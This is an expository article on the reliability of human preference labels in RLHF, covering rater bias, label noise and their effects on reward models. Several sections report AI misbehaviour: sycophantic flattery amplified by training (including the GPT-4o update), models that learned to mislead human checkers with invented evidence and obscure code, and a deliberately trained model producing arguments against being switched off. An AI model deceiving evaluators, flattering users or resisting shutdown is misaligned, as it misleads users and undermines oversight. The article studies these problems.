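Newer studies report both lower and higher agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time, with ties counted as a verdict. They seldom preferred opposite ideas, so many of the mismatches were between a preference and a tie. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI answers, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Correlation is a looser measure than exact agreement, because people's scores only have to rise and fall together. A correlation this high also suggests that the answers differed greatly in quality or that the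 raters shared a clear standard.

Disagreement between two people can come from error or from a real difference in what they want. Let $s$ be the share of pairs on which two raters actually prefer the same answer, and let $A$ be the rate at which each agrees with herself. If their errors are independent and equally common on every pair, then

$$\text{agreement between raters} = sA + (1-s)(1-A)$$

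The first term covers pairs on which they want the same thing and either both report it correctly or both get it wrong. The second covers pairs on which they want different things and one of them makes a mistake.

The 63% agreement on HH-RLHF fits very different values of $s$. If raters never made mistakes, so that $A$ is 100%, two raters would want different things on 37% of pairs. If they always wanted the same thing, each would mislabel about 24% of pairs. With the 68% repeat rate from the memory study, $s$ comes to 86%. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different people judging different material. To find the real value of $s$, a developer has to show the same raters some of the same pairs again.

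The kidney study found a large difference between people. On the most evenly split pair of patients, 53% of all choices went to one patient and 47% to the other, yet on average participants made their own usual choice 86% of the time. Most participants had a fairly stable view, but they differed on which patient to choose. A majority vote would have shown only a narrow win for one patient. Qiu and colleagues' raters showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. They repeated their own scores for meaning in 19 of 24 cases, but their agreement with each other on meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

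### Consistent mistakes

Asking a rater the same question twice reveals only errors that change between occasions, so it does not reveal when a rater always reads "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend.

Whether a repeated comparison reveals a habit can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose someone always clicks on the left-hand answer. If the developer shows the pair again in the same order, she agrees with herself 100% of the time. If the developer swaps the answers, as Boerstler and colleagues did at random, she picks the opposite answer after every swap. Swapping doesn't reveal a habit based on the answers themselves, such as always choosing the longer one, because the person picks the same answer in either order.

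A developer who selects raters by consistency can end up keeping the less accurate ones. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs. A rater who always picks the longer answer will repeat all her choices when shown the same pairs again, but only 60% of them will be right. Another rater, who judges each answer on its merits but makes a random mistake one time in five, will be right 80% of the time but repeat only 68% of her choices.

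## Which errors push many raters in the same direction?

If one rater always picks the longer answer and another always picks the shorter one, their biases largely cancel out. But if most raters favour the longer answer, collecting more labels only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Researchers have looked for such shared biases in how people respond to an answer's position, length, tone and agreement with the user.

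### Position and length

Position bias is fairly easy to deal with. Suppose every rater unknowingly adds 0.5 points to the right-hand answer, and one answer is really 1 point better than the other. With $\beta = 1$, raters choose the better answer 82% of the time when it is on the right and 62% when it is on the left. If the developer places the answers at random, raters choose the better one 72% of the time on average, slightly less than the 73% for unbiased raters.

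The shop studies don't show how strongly position affects people comparing AI answers, but random placement helps whatever the size of the effect. Researchers sometimes also tell raters to ignore the order, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee did in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), but raters can hardly follow that instruction if they don't know that position affects them.

Random placement does not correct a preference for longer answers, because an answer is equally long on either side of the screen. If raters add 0.5 points for length and the worse answer is longer, they choose the better answer only 62% of the time. A preference for length is also harder to call a mistake, since longer answers are often more complete. But it clearly did harm in a 2023 case cited in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), where a model trained on upvotes from the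 question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

A reward model may favour length even if the raters didn't. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing some of the labels at random. With the original labels, the correlation between an answer's score and its length was 0.16. With half the labels reversed, which left no information about anyone's preferences, it was 0.39. Wu seems to have used a different correlation measure for the second figure, so the comparison is rough. Some of the length bias in reward models may therefore come from how they learn. To find out what raters contribute, a developer has to look at the labels themselves.

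### Confident tone

The main evidence on tone comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), which tested much weaker models than today's. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either simple or complex language. One group of raters marked errors in the answers, another scored their overall quality, and a third judged how assertive and complex they were. The study covered 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves.

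Raters missed factual errors in general, but they missed more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers did, whereas the researchers found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but this is weaker evidence of bias than the results on factual errors. Assertive answers may really have been better, or raters may have judged good answers to be more assertive. The factual error results avoid this problem because an answer's tone can't change whether its claims are true. Their main weakness is that the people who checked the facts knew the hypothesis.

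Another experiment in the same paper suggests that raters' general impression of an answer affects how they judge its accuracy. Some answers responded to a different request from the one shown. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The students who disliked a cold teacher's accent made a similar mistake. A separate group of raters scored the answers' quality. Factual errors marked by the first group lowered these scores much less than refusals to answer did.

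### Agreement with the user

AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether human labels encourage this. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices with the others held constant. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

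These figures concern agreement with the user, who may not share the rater's views. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed five raters, for each of 266 misconceptions, a message from a user who held it, a persuasive reply that endorsed it and a reply that explained why it was wrong. The raters usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had no personal stake in these beliefs and couldn't look anything up, so many who preferred the false reply probably did so because they believed it rather than because it pleased them.

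Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined newer data as well and found a more mixed picture. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the answer that people preferred was more, equally or less validating than the other:

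| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | More minus less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more validating answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third, which covers raters from five countries.

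Many of these preferences were reasonable, because the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The results varied much more across datasets for invalid claims on moral or interpersonal matters. The difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less validating answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally like flattery. But unlike Sharma and colleagues, they didn't adjust for other qualities, so some validating answers may have won because they were clearer or more detailed.

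Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a false belief. Raters may hold the belief themselves, or they may find the agreeing answer kinder even if they don't. If shared belief matters much, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. The large difference in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge replies to their own prompts, fits this. But the comparison is not a good test, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

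### Shared working conditions

Raters might also lean the same way because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who label under sustained stress may come to reward different answers, perhaps ones that immediately offer strong emotional validation. If a contractor's whole workforce were under the same strain, its raters would still agree with one another, so the usual agreement checks would not reveal the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on this hypothesis yet, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than rank answers.

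Even if the strain pushed raters in different directions on different days, it would make averaging less effective. For $n$ labels whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the equivalent number of independent labels is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred labels are worth about nine.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Most of the biases measured so far are modest, but training can turn a slight lean in the labels into a strong habit in the model. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens for sycophancy. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, so with $\tau = 0.1$ the agreeing answers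 gain a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, over the corrections:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 7.4}{0.2 \times 7.4 + 0.8} \approx 0.65$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the trained model agrees with the false belief 65% of the time. At $\tau = 0.05$, it would do so 93% of the time. If raters had leaned just as slightly towards the correction, agreement would have fallen to 3% at $\tau = 0.1$. The result also depends on the starting model. With the original ratings and $\tau = 0.1$, a model that agreed only once in a thousand answers before training would still agree less than once in a hundred afterwards.

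When answers that agree with the user vary in score, comparing their average score with that of other answers predicts only under weak training whether the model will become more or less sycophantic. Stronger training concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, so a few highly rated sycophantic answers can make the model more sycophantic even if agreeing answers score worse on average.

Shapira and colleagues then looked for such gaps in public reward models. For questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on these prompts and less common on the rest. This supports their account of how training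 amplifies a score gap. It is weaker evidence that raters caused the gap, because a reward model can favour agreement for other reasons, much as Wu's reward model favoured length after training on noise.

### Sound labels that spread a bias

Raters can also spread a bias they don't share. Hahm and colleagues showed this with a model they had deliberately trained to behave badly. When a prompt contained "can you", the model tended to write either a good answer that kept mentioning AI or a poor, often harmful answer that didn't. A rater who picked the better answer would therefore usually pick the one that kept mentioning AI.

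In one test, 20 raters picked the best and worst of four answers to each prompt. On 36.05% of the 993 usable prompts, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst did not. The reverse happened on only 1.31%. The choices were sensible, since the raters had to judge qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy and generally chose better answers. But a label records only which answer the rater preferred, so a reward model can learn to reward mentions of AI as well as those qualities.

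Hahm and colleagues used labels from GPT-4.1 for the training itself. In 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content, the resulting reward model gave the higher score to the version that mentioned AI, although GPT-4.1 usually chose the version that didn't. After further training, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100%. When the model generated up to 16 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the same approach also amplified sexist propaganda, arguments against switching the model off, and promotion of particular brands.

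The effect disappeared when Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer about equally good. A weaker effect appeared when the biased answers were only slightly better. It is an open question whether ordinary models' biased answers also tend to be better when nobody has arranged it. If they are, more careful raters would not solve the problem, because they would choose the better answer even more consistently.

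### Raters misled by trained models

Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model could also make people worse at judging its answers. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge answers from before and after training. In one task, 35 raters had three minutes to check an answer to a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. The raters earned more for correct judgments.

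| Wrong answers that raters accepted as correct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model trained on judgments of that task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate. One kind of model learned to support wrong answers with more coherent arguments and more believable invented evidence. The other learned to write programs that were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tended to try. Raters spent as much time on these answers as on those from before training, or slightly more.

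In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results. During training, the code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passages at all. Without that information, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can earn a higher score only by sounding correct. The code also cut short about a third of the programming prompts. Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information by design, since human judges often lack the full context too, but the team's paper doesn't mention this.

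Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages and a newer model, using the reward model trained on general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did not rerun the other two settings or the experiments with people. The original experiments with people still show that a persuasive model can fool people who are trying to catch it. But they are poor evidence that ordinary training produces such a model, because giving correct answers may be an easier way to earn a high score when the model has access to the passage.

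### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory involved feedback from users, not paid raters. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

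OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". We can't tell from its account how much the thumbs data alone contributed.

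The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such measures even if it does so by flattering users.

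By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let such problems block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

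Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that deployed models trained on user feedback have done so. But they think feedback from paid raters differs in important ways, and that the experiments by Wen and colleagues provide little evidence about how far models trained on paid raters' feedback act on that incentive.

### Mistakes, regrets and harmful wishes

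A thumbs-up for a bad answer isn't always an error. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he feels well and has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets, and he likes a reply that praises him for trusting his body.

He may believe that people who feel well don't need the tablets. If so, he is mistaken about the facts and would probably not have liked the reply if he had known better. Raters make the same kind of mistake when they want a correct answer but choose a confident one because they overlook its false claims.

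Or he may know about the risk, enjoy the encouragement anyway, and wish a week later that the reply had argued with him. By promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, OpenAI treats the later view as the better guide. The economist Robert Sugden, who published Kahneman's letters about conflicting preferences, sees no good reason for the general assumption behind this, that people have a true set of preferences beneath their inconsistent choices which reflection can uncover. On his view, the man wanted different things a week apart, and the later wish does not make the earlier one an error.

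Nor does reflection before a choice reliably lead to the preference that lasts, as the poster study by Wilson and colleagues suggests.

A third man might understand the risk, think it over, and still want praise for stopping his tablets. His thumbs-up would accurately report his preference, but training on it could still harm him. A developer could discover the first man's mistake by checking the facts and the second man's regret by asking again a week later. Neither check would change the third man's answer. Since his label is accurate, a developer who declines to train on it has to justify that by his welfare.

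## What goes wrong when every label is assumed equally accurate?

If most raters favour long or flattering answers, their labels will be less accurate on some pairs than on others. The usual Bradley–Terry fit can't represent this, because it uses the same $\beta$ for every label. Developers sometimes add a flip rate $\varepsilon$ to allow for mistakes, but they often use the same rate for every label too.

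An early example is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained software agents on people's choices between short video clips of the agents' behaviour. It assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers will match the person's preference by chance, so the flip rate is 0.05. Some allowance for error is reasonable, because under the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, a rater comparing answers 8 points apart picks the worse one about once in 3,000 tries, and people surely press the wrong button more often than that. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that the 2017 paper did not explain why it chose 10%, and estimates the figure from the data instead.

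### The flip formula

Suppose that raters who made no slips would choose answer A over answer B with probability $p$. A label can favour A because the rater preferred A and recorded it correctly, or because the rater preferred B and the label was a flip. The share of labels favouring A is therefore

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what flips do to a majority:

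$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If every label were equally reliable, repeated judgments in the memory study would imply a flip rate of roughly $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At that rate, a majority keeps 60% of its lead over an even split, so if 73% of raters prefer A, 64% of the labels will favour it. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the labels contain no information, and above 0.5 the majority reverses. Developers can often ignore random flips below 0.5 because, with enough labels, the majority on each pair still favours the answer that most raters prefer.

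But developers need more labels to detect a smaller lead. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a version of DPO that allows for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$, and proves an upper bound on its error. The bound is proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. To keep the same bound, a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as with no flips, which is about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

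### Large gaps shrink most

Flips also distort the scores. A reward model that ignores them treats $p'$ as if it were $p$, and infers the score gap that would produce it:

| True score gap | Raters who prefer the better answer | Labels that favour it at ε = 0.2 | Gap inferred from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95% | 77% | 1.22 |
| Very large | nearly 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

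However bad the worse answer is, a fifth of the labels will favour it, so the inferred gap can never exceed $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39.

Flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. A gap of 1 keeps 57% of its size, and a gap of 3 keeps only 41%. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, flips would act like a lower $\beta$, and the developer could compensate by weakening the penalty $\tau$. Because the shrinkage is uneven, the inferred gaps don't add up. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, and B is 1 point better than C. The gaps inferred from the labels are 0.57 each, which should put A 1.14 points above C, but direct comparisons of A and C give a gap of only 0.99. No set of scores fits all three gaps. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best-fitting scores put A 0.52 points above B and B 0.52 points above C, so A is 1.04 points above C.

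Whether shrinking the gaps between scores matters depends on how the developer uses them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. The right order is enough to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, because shrinking the gaps does not change which answer comes first.

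Putting every pair in the right order is not enough when training trades one prompt off against another. Suppose a change to the language model makes its answers to five prompts 1 point better each and its answers to two prompts 3 points worse each. The true total falls by 1 point, but the total calculated from the inferred gaps rises by 0.4, so training would favour the change. Flipped labels therefore lead the developer to underrate rare but serious failures.

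### The same split from a bias

Suppose a short answer is really 0.5 points better than a long one, but raters unknowingly add 0.8 points for length. The long answer then seems 0.3 points better to them, and 57% choose it.

Raters with no such bias who flip 20% of their labels at random would produce an almost identical split in the other direction. Without the flips, 62% of them would choose the short answer, and with them, 57% would. In either group, two raters would agree 51% of the time, so the developer could not use the agreement rate to tell which group had done the labelling.

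Collecting more labels helps with random flips but makes the bias worse. With the biased raters, the majority of 101 labels favours the wrong answer about 93% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 practically always does. With random flips, the majority favours the right answer at the same rates.

Correcting for a constant flip rate would also backfire. A developer who assumes $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 will conclude that without flips 62% would have chosen the long answer, rather than 57%, and will increase the long answer's lead from 0.3 points to 0.5.

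Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on HH-RLHF. In some runs they reversed labels at random, and in others they chose which labels to reverse by length, so that shorter answers seemed better. The table gives the share of test pairs that the trained models ranked correctly, for plain DPO and for Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels:

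| Labels reversed | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

Plain DPO and Dr. DPO each lost 2 points or less when 20% of labels were reversed at random, but when the same number were reversed by length, DPO lost 9 points and Dr. DPO did no better than guessing. The individual figures are rough, since DPO did slightly better with 20% of labels reversed by length than with 10%, but the overall difference between random and length-based reversal is still large.

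Disagreements in real data can be partly random and partly shared. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare the electronic structures of pairs of crystals, then compared their choices with a numerical score. In the training data, 21% of votes contradicted the score, but the fitted model attributed only about 5% of labels to mistakes.

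A separate test used ten experts who had all judged the same 200 pairs. If two experts each departed from the score at random 21% of the time, they would disagree with each other on 33% of pairs. Okabe and colleagues made this calculation using each expert's own rate, and 44 of the 45 pairings of experts disagreed less than predicted. They report that the difference is not fully explained by some pairs being harder, which could also lead experts to depart from the score together. They think the experts see something that the score misses. Raters who all overvalued length would produce the same pattern, so the test can show that people share a standard, but not that the standard is good.

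### Wu's reversed labels

In the same paper that reports tests of raters for choice blindness, Wu measured how reversed labels affect reward models. Wu randomly reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. At each rate, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) five times and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) three times, then tested the models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

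Wu's main measure is the margin, the average amount by which a reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin halved when 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The flip formula predicts halving at about 15% for true gaps of 3 and 25% for very small gaps. DeBERTa's result is close to this prediction, but Gemma's margin shrank less than predicted. The reason is unclear, though a model that goes through the data only once may not reach the scores that best fit the labels.

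Accuracy on the test pairs changed much less, and Wu calls it "virtually unchanged". That is too strong. A reward model that has learned nothing still gets 50%, and the fall of 17.4 points at the highest rate took accuracy down to about that level. The clean model must therefore have started near 67%, with only about 17 points to lose:

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Share of the clean model's lead over guessing |
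|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | all of it |

Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller than it is. The flip formula applies to accuracy as well as preferences, so if 15% of the test labels are wrong at random, a measured fall of 4.5 points corresponds to a real fall of 6.4. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF labels were already wrong before the experiment, so the reward models were also learning from more errors than the stated rates imply.

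Wu is right that a developer could easily miss a 0.9-point fall in accuracy. Yet with 10% of labels reversed, the reward model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. With 30% reversed, it ranked 20% of them differently. Many of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy score because some corrected mistakes and others introduced them.

It is less clear how much harm a smaller margin does. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a language model very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to write. But they note that developers commonly rescale scores before training, which would undo a uniform halving of the margins. Rescaling can't restore the relative size of large and small gaps, and when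 it enlarges the margin, it also enlarges the effect of anything else that influences the scores.

Length is one such influence. Its correlation with the score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.22 with 10% or 20% reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed. Random flips don't favour long answers, but they weaken the evidence for everything the raters cared about, so the reward model's existing lean towards length makes up more of what is left. At 50% the correlation fell back to 0.15, because the scores had become nearly equal. (Wu's figure of 0.39 for that rate is a rank correlation.)

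### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Wu then used a method called best-of-N to test whether the damaged reward models could still pick out good answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, first from one answer alone, then from 2, 4, 8 and so on up to all 64. The clean reward model then scored the selected answers.

The clean model's picks were 0.335 points better than a random answer. The improvement shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and at 50% it was close to zero. Yet every reward model, including the one trained with half its labels reversed, gave its picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. This would happen even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores will therefore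 see apparent progress whether or not the answers are getting better.

The failure at 50% was also inevitable, because those labels contain no information about what anyone preferred. The gradual decline at lower rates is more informative, but the judge was the same kind of reward model, trained on clean labels. The experiment therefore measures how far the other models' choices departed from the clean model's, including its tendency to favor longer answers, and not how much worse a person would have found the answers. Wu also did not train a language model against the damaged scores.

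### Reports that training tolerates flips

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion from a similar experiment. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, including HH-RLHF, and reported that performance was unaffected until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

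These percentages also overstate how well the models perform because they don't account for guessing. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, random guessing would get 50% of pairs right, which is already 71% of that best. A model that retains 95% of its best accuracy still gets about 67% of pairs right, but one that retains 79% gets only 55% right and has lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing. The lowest figure, 79%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. The other three models retained 89% to 93% on the same data.

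Apart from this, the two studies agree. Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels moved the reward models' predicted probabilities towards 0.5 but did not push most of them past it. If a reward model gives the better answer a 90% chance of winning, flipping 20% of the labels should lower this to 74%. Both predictions count as correct, so accuracy stays the same, but the margin falls by about half. Wu also found that the share of predictions that were both confident and correct fell from 39% to almost nothing, while confident mistakes did not become more common.

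Some loss of confidence may even improve a reward model. In one dataset that Shen and colleagues used, flipping 30% of labels cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how label errors affect the language model itself. They used DPO to train a small model to summarise forum posts and hold conversations, treating a larger reward model's preferences as the true ones and adding errors to them. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model. Below an error rate of 30%, each further 10 points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, each further 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points.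 Training still improved the model slightly at 45% but made it worse at 50%. The flip formula would suggest this steep fall, since the number of labels needed to offset the errors quadruples between 40% and 45%.

Researchers don't always mean the same thing by an error rate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with 25% random label noise performed nearly as well on two benchmarks as it did with clean labels, though it lost more on difficult conversations and reasoning than on safety. With 100% noise it performed roughly at chance, so the noise must have replaced labels at random rather than reversing them. About half of the random labels would still favour the right answer, so 25% noise reverses only about 12.5% of labels.

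What a model already knows can also make up for bad labels. In *PaTaRM* (2025), an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model fell to chance when half the labels were flipped, while one that judges answers against written criteria did better. The labels can't have taught it which answers people preferred, so it must have relied mainly on earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar difference on questions with checkable answers. Some models kept improving at mathematics and science with 70% of the reference answers wrong, while others got worse at 50%. A developer therefore can't assume that a tolerance of 30% to 40% applies to a new model or subject.

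### Errors on close pairs

All these tolerance results for preference labels come from errors that favour neither answer consistently. Wu also tried reversing a chosen 30% of the labels instead of a random 30%. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. DeBERTa then ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random. Reversing the labels on the pairs with the largest margins changed the ranking of only 23% of test pairs, about the same as reversing a random 30%.

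Wu concludes that mistakes on close pairs are especially dangerous, which would matter because raters make most of their mistakes there. But the result is surprising, because reversing every label on two answers that are really 3 points apart makes the worse one seem 3 points better, compared with only 0.2 points if they are 0.2 points apart. By this reasoning, reversing the clear pairs should do far more damage, and Wu does not explain why it did less.

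The experiments by Gao and colleagues also give reason for doubt. Two of their three kinds of error fell mostly on close pairs, and neither did noticeably more harm than labels flipped evenly across all pairs at the same overall rate. Their errors were more realistic than Wu's in one respect, because a rater who can't tell two answers apart will be wrong about half the time, whereas Wu made every label in the chosen group wrong. Raters would show such a bias against the better answer only if something such as length misled them on nearly all the close pairs.

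Even if errors on close pairs do no special harm, assuming the same flip rate for every label wastes information. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, far more than Wu's 10% to 15%, and argues that these errors are concentrated on ambiguous prompts. If all the errors came from pairs on which raters had no preference, a developer who applied the 39% rate to every label would trust labels based on firm preferences no more than labels chosen at random.

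## How can a reward model estimate how reliable each label is?

A developer can estimate label reliability by adding parameters to the Bradley–Terry model and fitting them along with the scores. The simplest addition is a single flip rate, the probability that a label is reversed, for the whole dataset. Other models add a reliability parameter for each rater or a variance for each answer, or use the time a rater took to choose. Each needs information that a list of chosen and rejected answers may not contain.

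### One flip rate for the whole dataset

A developer who knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$ can allow for flips directly when fitting the scores. Chowdhury and colleagues correct the training penalty instead. Let $\ell$ be the usual penalty for a label as recorded, and $\bar\ell$ the penalty if the label were reversed. Their robust version of DPO minimises

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\bar\ell}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

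Averaged over random flips, the corrected penalty equals the penalty that error-free labels would give. Suppose the model scores A 1 point above B, and the rater prefers A. The usual penalty for a correct label is 0.31. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected penalty is −0.02 for a correct label and 1.65 for a flipped one. Four correct labels and one flipped label therefore average 0.31.

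The correction adds the same amount, $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, to the strength with which every label pushes on the scores, without identifying which labels are wrong. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, that amount is 1/3. Suppose a pair has four correct labels and one flipped label, and the better answer is already 3 points ahead. Without the correction, the correct labels push with a combined strength of 0.19 and the flipped one with 0.95, so the gap shrinks. With the correction, these strengths become 1.52 and 1.29, so the gap can keep growing.

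A common alternative, conservative DPO, adds $\varepsilon\bar\ell$ instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence but shrinks the gaps further. With 20% of labels flipped, it shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.34, while an ordinary fit shrinks it to 0.57.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested these methods with simulated errors. They trained GPT-2 to finish film reviews positively, used a sentiment classifier's score as the true measure of quality, and reversed 40% of the labels at random. Plain DPO scored an average of 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as plain DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. The conditions were favourable because every label was equally likely to be reversed, as the method assumes.

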